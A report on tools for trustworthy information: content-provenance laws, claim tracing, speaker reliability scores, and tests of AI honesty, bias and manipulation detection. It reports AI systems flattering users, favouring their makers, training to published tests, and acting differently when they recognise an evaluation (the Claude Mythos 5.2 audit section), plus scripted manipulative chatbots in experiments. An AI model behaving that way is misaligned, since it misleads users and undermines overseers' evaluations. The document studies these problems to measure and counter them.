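A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply with the Act. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says signatories will use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer the public free detection. By 2 February 2027 they must have a shared way of sending a query to the right detector, so that fact-checkers don't have to try each company's tool in turn. IPTC notes that the Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and that no existing technique meets all four requirements.

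California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August, covers images, video and audio but not text. Two amendments followed on 30 September. SB 1000 extends the law from systems with more than a million monthly users to any generator that the public in the state can use (bill text at CalMatters, 2026). It keeps the hidden marking requirement but drops an earlier duty to offer users a visible label. The other amendment is AB 2713 (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026). From January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data, show it to users and avoid knowingly stripping it. Camera makers' duties begin in 2028. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

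Young and colleagues object that engineers can't make the mark California requires, one that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", though the law requires this only "to the extent technically feasible". They also warn that platforms may end up displaying unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, because it too follows a widely adopted standard. AB 2713 keeps the "widely adopted" test, so this objection still seems to apply. Free public detectors also let a forger keep altering an image until it is no longer flagged. SB 1000 lets companies limit access to prevent such misuse.

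Freely downloadable models are harder to regulate. Before their experiment, Nemecek and colleagues switched off the watermark built into Stable Diffusion XL, and a propagandist could do the same. The laws will therefore probably make honest and careless use of AI more visible, but have less effect on deliberate forgery.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

There is no equivalent of C2PA for claims yet. Forethought proposes software that would let a reader tap any claim and see the citations, data and assumptions behind it. Suppose a newspaper reports that free night buses cut road deaths by 30 per cent. It cites a charity's report, which cites a council briefing, which cites a study of one city. But the study found 30 per cent fewer deaths among drivers under 25 at weekends, not among all road users.

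The software would first split the sentence into separate claims: that deaths fell, that they fell by 30 per cent, and that the buses caused the fall. It would tag each claim as original or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. Then it would follow each citation, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Here it would find that the council briefing had dropped the words about young drivers. Where a text cites nothing, the software would estimate where it came from. That could expose the five thousand fake accounts reporting a real bridge failure, if the wording and timing of their posts suggested a single author.

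Circular sourcing occurs when reports cite one another and none of them rests on outside evidence. An online encyclopedia might repeat a newspaper's mistake, and the newspaper might later cite the encyclopedia in support. If the software stores every citation as an arrow from the citing document to the one it cites, it can find the loops, treat each as a single source and check whether any arrow leads from it to outside evidence.

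Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim by hand through 242 papers that discussed whether a protein known from Alzheimer's disease damages muscle in a different illness. Later papers mostly cited those that supported the idea and neglected those that undermined it, which made it look like established fact. Few people have time to do this for even one claim, but cheap AI labour might make it routine.

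The last step is to pass trust along the chain. Forethought gives no formula for this, but a simple one shows why shared sources matter. Suppose the study has a 0.8 chance of being sound, and each of the three links between it and the newspaper has a 0.9 chance of being faithful. The chance that the newspaper's claim has sound support is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.58. Suppose a second newspaper reports the same thing through three links of its own. If the software treats the two reports as independent, it calculates a combined chance of 0.83, but because both depend on one study, the correct figure is 0.74. With ten newspapers, the mistaken method gives more than 0.99, while the correct figure can never exceed 0.8. Repetition could therefore mislead a system that overlooks shared sources, just as fake accounts can mislead a reader who counts them as separate people.

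Forethought acknowledges that the software's own errors also accumulate. Suppose each link in a chain requires three automated steps: finding the cited document, finding the right passage, and judging whether it supports the claim. Four links then take twelve steps. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, only 54 per cent of traces will be entirely right. With 99 per cent accuracy at each step, 89 per cent will be. If accuracy stays at 95 per cent but a second check catches half the errors, 74 per cent will be. Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a model that misreads one statistical table will probably misread similar ones. More traces may then be entirely right, but the wrong ones will share the same mistakes, which are harder for readers to notice.

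Forethought's other worry is that a tracing system becomes useful only once it covers a great deal, so its builders would learn slowly whether they had designed it well. Parts of it could be useful much sooner, such as a button that checks whether a cited paper contains the claim an author attributes to it. The button checks only one link, so errors have little chance to build up.

### Scoring speakers

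Nobody can trace every claim, so readers also judge claims by who makes them. Forethought's design for reliability tracking starts with a database of a public figure's statements. Software would sample these statements, record their dates and class each as a factual claim, a forecast or a promise. It would then check factual claims against primary sources, forecasts against later events, and promises against what the person did and when. Users would see a separate rating for each class, since someone who states facts accurately may still forecast badly. They could also inspect the judgements behind each rating.

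A reliability score depends heavily on how the software picks statements. Human fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look doubtful or important, so a politician's tally of false ratings does not show how often they say false things. Random sampling avoids this problem but requires checking many statements. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen statements are accurate, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent, which is too wide a range to rank most politicians. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the software checks and how thoroughly.

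The Brier score is a well-established measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

If seven of ten events happen, a pundit who called all ten certain scores 0.30, worse than someone who always says 50 per cent. A second pundit, who gave each event a 70 per cent chance, scores 0.21. A third, who gave 90 per cent to the seven that happened and 20 per cent to the three that didn't, scores 0.019.

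Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely expects a score of 0.21 (lower is better) by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50 per cent and 0.30 by claiming certainty. But the score also depends on how hard the questions are, so someone who predicts only near-certain events, such as sunrises, will score very well. Comparing forecasters fairly requires giving them the same questions or adjusting for difficulty.

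AI forecasters are the easiest to score in this way, because they will answer any number of questions with exact probabilities, and developers can give them the same questions they give human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such test, ForecastBench, which asks about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. It compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

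In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The square roots of these scores imply that the superforecasters' forecasts were typically about 28 percentage points from the outcome and the model's about 32. Models were already forecasting better than ordinary members of the public. On a linear extrapolation of successive models' scores, models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the gap may well have closed.

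A good record on such questions may not carry over to long-range ones, which take years to check. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests training capable models only on old data and asking them about later events whose outcomes are already known. Finnveden also suggests having AI write and settle forecasting questions in bulk.

### Vague claims, disputed facts, gaming and defamation

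Most public statements are much harder to score than a stated probability. "Crime is out of control" might mean that crime rose this year, or that it is higher than in similar countries. Forethought's best guess is that the score should be an average over the plausible readings. If the software gives the first reading a 60 per cent chance of being the intended one and judges it false, and gives the second a 40 per cent chance and judges it true, the claim scores 0.4. This is fair to careless speakers, but it also gives partial credit to people who are vague on purpose, so a separate score for clarity would help.

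Forethought suggests marking disputed claims as controversial or letting users choose which sources to trust. But if users choose, each political side may end up with a scorecard on which its own politicians do well. Bridging, which Community Notes uses to find agreement between opposing sides, could give a shared verdict, but only on claims where the sides agree.

Speakers would also adapt to being scored. A commentator who had made ten statements, five of them false, could add ninety dull truths and reach 95 per cent accuracy. Deleting forecasts that turned out badly would also raise a score. Forethought proposes tracking who says interesting things and who deletes posts. Weighting statements by how many people they reached would also make padding less effective.

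People with poor ratings may sue. American law gives raters considerable protection, because a public figure must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In 2022 a federal court in California dismissed the journalist John Stossel's suit over fact-checking labels on his Facebook videos, treating the labels as opinion. A reliability score with a published method would probably also count as opinion, but the findings behind it, such as "broke this promise", are statements of fact that software can get wrong. In England the publisher must prove that a defamatory statement is true or find another defence. Forethought recommends a transparent method that presents ratings as the output of stated rules. Prompt correction also matters, because an operator who leaves up a known error is harder to defend.

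### When honesty pays

Forethought expects these tools to help mostly by changing what people say in the first place. As in the economics of crime, a lie is worth telling if the gain exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure. Suppose a false claim would bring a campaign £10,000 in donations, and exposure would cost it £100,000. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected cost is £5,000, so lying is profitable. If tracing tools raise the chance to 20 per cent, the expected cost rises to £20,000, which is more than the campaign would gain.

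How much exposure harms a liar depends on how honest other people are, and both high and low levels of honesty tend to sustain themselves. In what Forethought calls a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, so a lie stands out, people think it worth investigating, and the liar suffers for it. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is unremarkable, exposure does liars little harm, and even people who would prefer to be honest lose out by being so.

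A tool might move a society from one to the other, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. The gain from lying is still £10,000, but the cost of exposure falls steadily from £100,000 when nobody lies to zero when everybody does. With a 20 per cent chance of exposure, lying pays only if more than half of speakers already lie, so a society in which 60 per cent lie would drift towards more lying. If a tool raised the chance of exposure to 40 per cent, the tipping point would rise to 75 per cent, and the same society would drift towards honesty.

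Wrongful accusations weaken the deterrent because they penalise honest speakers too. The deterrent depends on the difference between the chance of being exposed for lying and the chance of being falsely accused when telling the truth. In the original example, with a 20 per cent chance of exposure, a 12 per cent rate of false accusation would leave a difference of 8 points, worth £8,000, and the lie would be profitable again. Accumulated mistakes in automated tracing could therefore undo the deterrent even if the tools caught many liars. Anonymous accounts have no reputation to lose, and a speaker can still mislead people by selecting which true statements to make.

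The argument also depends on audiences punishing the lies they learn about, and the evidence from politics is discouraging. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues found that fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of his supporters, but did not change how they felt about him. In *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar* (2020), Swire-Thompson, Ecker and colleagues showed Americans true and false statements by politicians, then told them which were which. Participants felt no worse about the politicians when true and false statements were equal in number, and only very slightly worse when false statements far outnumbered true ones. Aird and colleagues (2018) had found a clearer drop in support among Australians in a similar experiment, *Does truth matter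 to voters?*, so the reaction may differ between countries.

These experiments gave people a few corrections in one sitting, whereas a rating that appeared beside a politician's name for years might have more effect. Politicians may also fear exposure more than voters' reactions justify. Before the 2012 American elections, Nyhan and Reifler sent randomly chosen state legislators letters about the damage that fact-checkers could do to their reputations. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), they reported that these legislators were less likely than others to receive a poor rating or have their accuracy questioned in public. But the result rests on a small number of cases, because either outcome was rare in both groups.

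Scoring sources on reliability should deter falsehoods more effectively where believing them costs the audience money. Investors, for example, have a financial reason to drop an unreliable source, which loyal voters lack. Forethought suggests selling assessments of companies' statements to investors who trade on them, and tracking forecasts inside organisations so that managers learn whose predictions to trust.

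### Trials of credibility labels

Ratings of news sites are the closest thing to reliability tracking that researchers have tested in daily use. Journalists at the company NewsGuard score news sites against published criteria, and its browser extension puts a coloured shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. Aslett, Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some Americans to install the extension, surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968 of them (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, 2022).

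After three weeks, the researchers could detect no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. Belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement did not fall either. Most participants read little unreliable news to begin with, which left little room for improvement. The heaviest readers of misinformation seemed to move to better sources, but the researchers call that evidence suggestive.

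Labels look more effective when people are deciding whether to share something. In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023) showed Americans headlines with a one-to-five-star rating of the source's trustworthiness. The stars made people less willing to share false headlines. But this was a survey that put the rating directly in front of participants, who only said what they would share. The NewsGuard trial recorded what people actually read over several weeks.

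Both trials depended on readers noticing a label and acting on it. A search engine or social network could instead use the same ratings to decide which links to show first. Reliable sites would then gain readers who had never looked at a rating, and unreliable ones would lose traffic even if their regular readers kept visiting. But this would give whoever set the ratings much more influence over what people read.

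## Testing whether AI systems are honest and even-handed

Context notes, tracing tools and reliability scores all depend on the language model that makes the judgements. If that model is biased towards one political party, the notes and scores will be too. Comparing several tools may not help, because different products can run on the same model and share its mistakes. The worst case is epistemic misalignment, in which a tool leads its users away from the truth in ways they cannot detect.

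Forethought therefore proposes testing the models themselves, using an open set of tests for what it calls epistemic virtues. It also wants regular rankings, written for journalists, of the main AI systems. It thinks stronger models may largely solve factual accuracy, leaving faults such as favouritism and flattery.

### Swap tests

Many political and moral questions have no agreed answer, so a tester can't easily tell from one reply whether a model is biased. In a swap test, the tester asks a question twice, changing one detail that should make no difference, and compares the replies. To test a model's loyalty to its maker, the tester changes the company, ideology or client named in the question. To test for sycophancy, the tester changes the user's stated opinion.

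Suppose a tester writes 200 short complaints about an AI company, for example that it kept customers' chats for two years after promising to delete them within a month. A chatbot rates the seriousness of each complaint from 0 to 10, once with its own maker named and once with a rival named. The ratings average 6.1 for the maker and 6.9 for the rival, a gap of 0.8. If the gap varies between complaints with a standard deviation of 2.0, the margin of error on the average gap is about ±0.28 (1.96 × 2.0 ÷ √200), so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 complaints, the margin would be about ±0.9, and the gap might be due to chance.

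Even a clear gap doesn't prove favouritism, because the rival may have a worse record on privacy, which a fair judge could take into account. The tester can check by putting the same questions to a third company's model. If that model rates the rival's offences 0.3 points more seriously than the maker's, about 0.5 points of the original gap still look like favouritism. That estimate is less certain than the original gap, with a margin of error of about 0.39 points if the third model's answers vary as much as the first's.

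The sycophancy version can use the café owner's weak plan for a second branch. In one prompt the user is proud of the plan, and in the other the user thinks it is poor. If the chatbot gives it 8 out of 10 in the first case and 5 in the second, the user's attitude has changed the score by three points. The words that differ between the prompts must not contain any evidence about the plan, though, because a user who mentions that takings are falling has given the chatbot a good reason to mark it down.

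A chatbot that rates every plan 8 out of 10 would pass this test even though it flatters the owners of bad plans. To detect the flattery, the tester needs to compare the ratings with an outside standard, such as which branches later closed.

### Calibration, clarity and precision

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 claims a 90 per cent chance of being true and only 70 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Testers can score its probabilities with a measure such as the Brier score, on which a model does worse on average if it exaggerates its confidence.

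A model can also avoid errors by giving answers with little content. The reply "there are many factors to consider" is never false, so a test of accuracy alone would reward it. Forethought's clarity test would penalise hedging that obscures the answer's position, and reward short summaries with citations that can be traced to the evidence.

Precision is a stricter standard. The tester, or more likely another AI model, lists every claim that a careful reader could reasonably draw from a reply and checks each against sources. For example, the study of free night buses found 30 per cent fewer deaths among drivers under 25 at weekends. If a chatbot reports that night buses cut road deaths by 30 per cent, a careful reader could conclude that the figure covers all road users and every day of the week. Both conclusions are false, and the reply loses marks for each.

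Forethought suggests a "pedantic mode" that users could switch on when exact wording matters. In this mode, a chatbot might write that, in one city, weekend deaths among drivers under 25 were 30 per cent lower after free night buses began. Some readers would still infer that the buses caused the fall, so a fully pedantic reply would have to say whether the evidence established that. Few people would want to read whole conversations in this style, but it would suit legal summaries and programs that need to extract claims without guessing.

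### Developers' tests of political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a swap test for politics. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair made a similar request from opposing political positions. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

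In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic also counted how often replies acknowledged the opposing view. Among the four models for which it gave figures, the rate ranged from 31 per cent for Llama 4 to 46 per cent for Opus 4.1. Anthropic treats acknowledging the opposing view as a good sign, but a tester looking for clarity might mark down some of the same caveats as hedging.

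Anthropic ran the test and used its own model as the grader, so the results could be biased in its favour. The grader did not rank Anthropic's models first, which counts against crude favouritism. Anthropic also had other models regrade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. They differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

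The set-up may have affected the scores more than the grader did. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot), which included instructions to be even-handed, but GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the missing instructions. The test also covered mainly American politics. It used only one reply per conversation, so it could not detect a model that drifts towards a user's views over a long conversation.

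For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. The replies OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero.

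Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. That could be a real asymmetry in the models, or OpenAI's liberal questions could have been more provocative. The five versions also ask somewhat different things. On the Mexican border, for example, one asks why conservatives oppose immigration there and another asks about the costs of an open border. These differences make the questions more like real conversations than Anthropic's matched pairs are, but also make it harder to tell what caused a difference in the replies.

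OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all replies showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a hundred were political, for example, up to 1 per cent of those could be biased.

Developers have since replaced all these models, but they still test for political even-handedness. Anthropic devoted a section to it in a June 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model.

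### Measuring flattery and manipulation

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran swap tests for sycophancy on five chatbots. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. They also often abandoned correct answers when asked whether they were sure. The training data was part of the cause. People comparing pairs of replies tended to prefer the one that matched the user's views, and developers use such preferences to adjust their models.

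Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used human judgement as the benchmark for sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering replies made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They still rated these replies as better and trusted the flattering model more. A company that tunes its chatbot for customer satisfaction could therefore make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

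In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in standard tests and in trials with users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The episode supports Forethought's argument that developers improve what they can measure.

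Manipulation is harder to measure by reading a chatbot's replies. Akbulut and colleagues counted appeals to fear, guilt and the like, but a chatbot can also mislead people by calmly presenting selected true facts. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes measuring the effect on people. Testers would have some people discuss a topic with the chatbot, then ask them related factual questions. If they did consistently worse than people who had not talked to it, the chatbot would probably be misleading them, whatever its tactics. Finnveden also suggests checking whether a chatbot becomes more evasive, or relies on different sources, when a question touches its maker's commercial interests.

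### Seven chatbots and the 2026 midterms

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the interim results of a large accuracy test that outsiders ran during the American midterm campaign. Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to collect 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resembled what voters really ask.

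In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong about a stated fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9 per cent of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote contained incorrect or out-of-date information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

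Claude's result shows that even-handedness is a poor guide to accuracy. A chatbot that gives Democrats and Republicans the same wrong deadline is even-handed but inaccurate. In Anthropic's test a year earlier, both Claude models had scored about 95 per cent for even-handedness. The results don't conflict, because the two tests used different versions of Claude and very different questions.

A model's training stops at a fixed date, so it needs to search the web for anything later. Before the midterms, Anthropic tested whether election questions prompted Claude to search, using more than 200 questions in three variations each. But searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots using addresses in every American county. The chatbots produced more than 3,000 voter guides with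 frequent errors, such as a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. Many of the errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written.

Accuracy does not necessarily improve with each new model. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots gave false claims in response to 35 per cent of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier.

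Gardner's project included something close to a swap test on language. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers asked the same voting questions in English and Spanish. The chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32 per cent of the Spanish questions and 14 per cent of the English ones. The project's test of political attacks used attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, with no matching set for Republicans, so it can't show whether the chatbots treated the parties alike.

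A chatbot might also give different answers to different voters. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying this, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. The researchers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, but they advise voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

### Standards and certifying bodies

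Tests like these don't settle how many errors are too many, or who should decide. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes a standard based on "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard avoids the question of whether a machine can intend to deceive, and it becomes more demanding as AI improves. Giving a wrong voter registration deadline would probably count as negligent now, since a chatbot with web access can check the election office's website, but guessing wrongly about an unpublished poll would not.

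Evans and colleagues envisage one kind of institution that certifies AI systems before release and another that rules on disputed statements afterwards. The second matters because no set of test questions covers everything millions of users will ask. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture such bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. Finnveden has a similar worry about laws against blatant falsehoods, and suggests narrower rules, such as a ban on paying developers to make their AI speak well of you.

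Developers already face political pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness results while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI". A certifier would face the same pressure, especially when testing even-handedness, because someone must first decide which questions have two reasonable sides. Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no consensus on the facts or the moral question. If officials could declare the safety of vaccines an open question, a chatbot might have to give a weak case equal space to pass the test.

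*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, the framework from Google DeepMind, would test this judgement directly. A trustworthy system should recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe disputes it, and should be able to explain why experts disagree when they do. When one fact changes, it should also update related ones. After the election of Pope Leo XIV, for example, a system may need to revise its answers about the Catholic Church's positions.

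The framework's second requirement is falsifiability, which means giving users enough information to prove a claim wrong. On request, the system would list its evidence, show how much weight it gave to conflicting sources, and state what would overturn its conclusion. But the reasoning that current models write out is sometimes a plausible justification for an answer they reached in another way. Some users also ignore longer explanations, and others trust an answer more merely because it comes with an explanation.

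DeepMind's researchers want the public, including experts and community representatives, to set the acceptable error rate for uses such as medicine and law. They also want developers to keep a public log of major changes to their models and retract false outputs. These proposals are not yet a test that a certifier could apply. Another framework, *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), explicitly offers principles rather than a validated scoring method.

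Some independent checking has begun before there is a formal standard. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. In Norway, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable developers' own reports are, but did not test the models. Outsiders can find missing information by reading a developer's report, but they have to rerun the tests to find a wrong result.

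### Training to the test

OpenAI uses its political bias evaluation to train models as well as to test them. Forethought hopes for this in part, but a model can learn to score well on a test without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can check its work, which also lets any developer train on them. Forethought suggests varying the methods from time to time. Testers could also keep some prompts secret. If a model scored 95 per cent on the published prompts and 80 per cent on equally difficult secret ones, most of the difference would probably come from training on the published ones.

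Secret questions don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its replies. In 43 per cent of transcripts, they linked a concrete choice the model made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how treating the situation as a test changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

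Those audits did not test for political bias, but swap tests may also be easy to recognise, since few users ask a chatbot to rate 200 complaints against its maker. Questions copied from real searches, as in Gardner's project, are harder to tell apart from ordinary use. Grading a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did, avoids the problem almost entirely. But only the developer has those conversations, so an outside evaluator would need a way to check them without exposing users' private messages.

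Rankings can be useful even if few people read them. Forethought concedes that most people will never look them up, and the weak effect of NewsGuard's labels on what people read suggests that it is right. But a journalist can report that a popular chatbot has started to favour its maker, and a developer may fix a fault to avoid that story. Companies that build note-writing or source-tracing tools can also use rankings to choose a model, and a careful choice affects everyone who uses the tool.

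## Assistants that warn a user, correct beliefs and brief decisions

Notes, source records and rankings show everyone the same information. A personal assistant works for one person, so it can follow a conversation as it happens and respond to what that person already believes. It advises the user but leaves the decision to them, whereas an AI representative can act on the user's behalf. An assistant could protect the user by flagging manipulation as it occurs, correcting a false belief afterwards, or preparing them for a decision before anyone pressures them.

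### Highlighting misleading rhetoric

Forethought proposes a highlighter that would run wherever people read and mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Suppose a newspaper column says, "A major study proves that free night buses save lives, and only a heartless council would cut them." The software would first pick out the claims, including the implied claim that no one could have a good reason to cut the buses. It would then fetch the study, whose finding applied only to young drivers at weekends in one city. Finally, classifiers would label the overstated citation and the loaded word "heartless".

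The software would also estimate how much each problem matters and decide which to show. The citation could change a reader's mind about the buses, so it might get a coloured highlight, a one-line explanation and a link to the passage in the study. "Heartless" might get a faint underline, or nothing if the column contained a dozen similar words. Authors could run the same checks on their own drafts.

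Forethought's cost estimate assumes a user who reads a 20-sentence page every two minutes, or 600 sentences an hour. It allows five calls to a language model per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, which comes to 3 million tokens an hour. At December 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. For any model on sale in late 2026, the hourly cost would be three times its price per million tokens, or $1.50 at 50 cents per million and $15 at $5 per million.

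Forethought thinks five calls per sentence is probably excessive. If a quick 200-token check cleared four sentences in five, and only the rest went through all five calls, the total would fall to 720,000 tokens, about a quarter of the original. Readers of the same article could also share one set of checks, as with context notes. But sharing works only for public text, and much of the manipulation that individuals face comes in private messages and chats.

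### Warnings during a manipulative conversation

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested live warnings on 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers scripted the chatbot to manipulate participants at ten points. For example, it flattered them, or praised one hotel warmly and described the alternative in one flat sentence. A separate model read each exchange. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, and the user saw a message with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to think again.

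Participants who got no warnings took the option the chatbot was pushing 71.7 per cent of the time, against 53.7 per cent for those who got warnings they could dismiss. Half of the unwarned group chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 13 per cent of the group with dismissable warnings. Compliance was 63.0 per cent among people who had to write a reply to each warning and about 60 per cent among those briefed on manipulative tactics beforehand, but neither result was clearly different from having no protection. With only 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed real effects, and it doesn't establish that dismissable warnings work better than the other kinds of protection.

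The warnings changed what people chose without making them better at noticing manipulation. All participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one, and the warned groups reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Perhaps the barking dog just made people pause. It may also have made them trust the chatbot less in general. The results can't separate these effects because the compliance figure counted only the choices where the chatbot was steering people.

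Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger effect in a study of 488 Americans. Their chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag on each manipulative reply, which they could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the possible motive. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale among participants who got the warnings, compared with 15.3 points among those who didn't.

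The researchers made the chatbot plan its tactic before writing each reply and based those warnings on the plan, an advantage no real product would have. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was only 0.01 to 0.11. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate warnings can help, but nobody yet has a detector that could supply them for subtle manipulation.

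Detection was easier in the *AI Watchdog* trial, where two human coders scored 0.78. It had five broad categories, compared with 17 tactics in the other study, and its scripted manipulation was fairly crude. Each participant saw 28 replies, ten of them scripted to manipulate. In the group with dismissable warnings, the detector still missed 1.3 of the ten on average and raised 4.1 alarms on other replies, so roughly a third of its warnings were probably false alarms. Neither trial included an honest chatbot, so neither could measure how often false alarms would turn people away from good advice.

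A warning also leaves people to work out what to do next. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, 40.5 per cent of the messages from participants with warnings showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. Sometimes the best advice would be to end the conversation, but the researchers worry about a "protective honeypot", in which warnings reassure people enough that they keep talking to a manipulative system.

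### Talking people out of false beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A chatbot then answered those particular reasons with evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth, and the effect lasted. The result was surprising because most earlier attempts to change such beliefs had achieved little.

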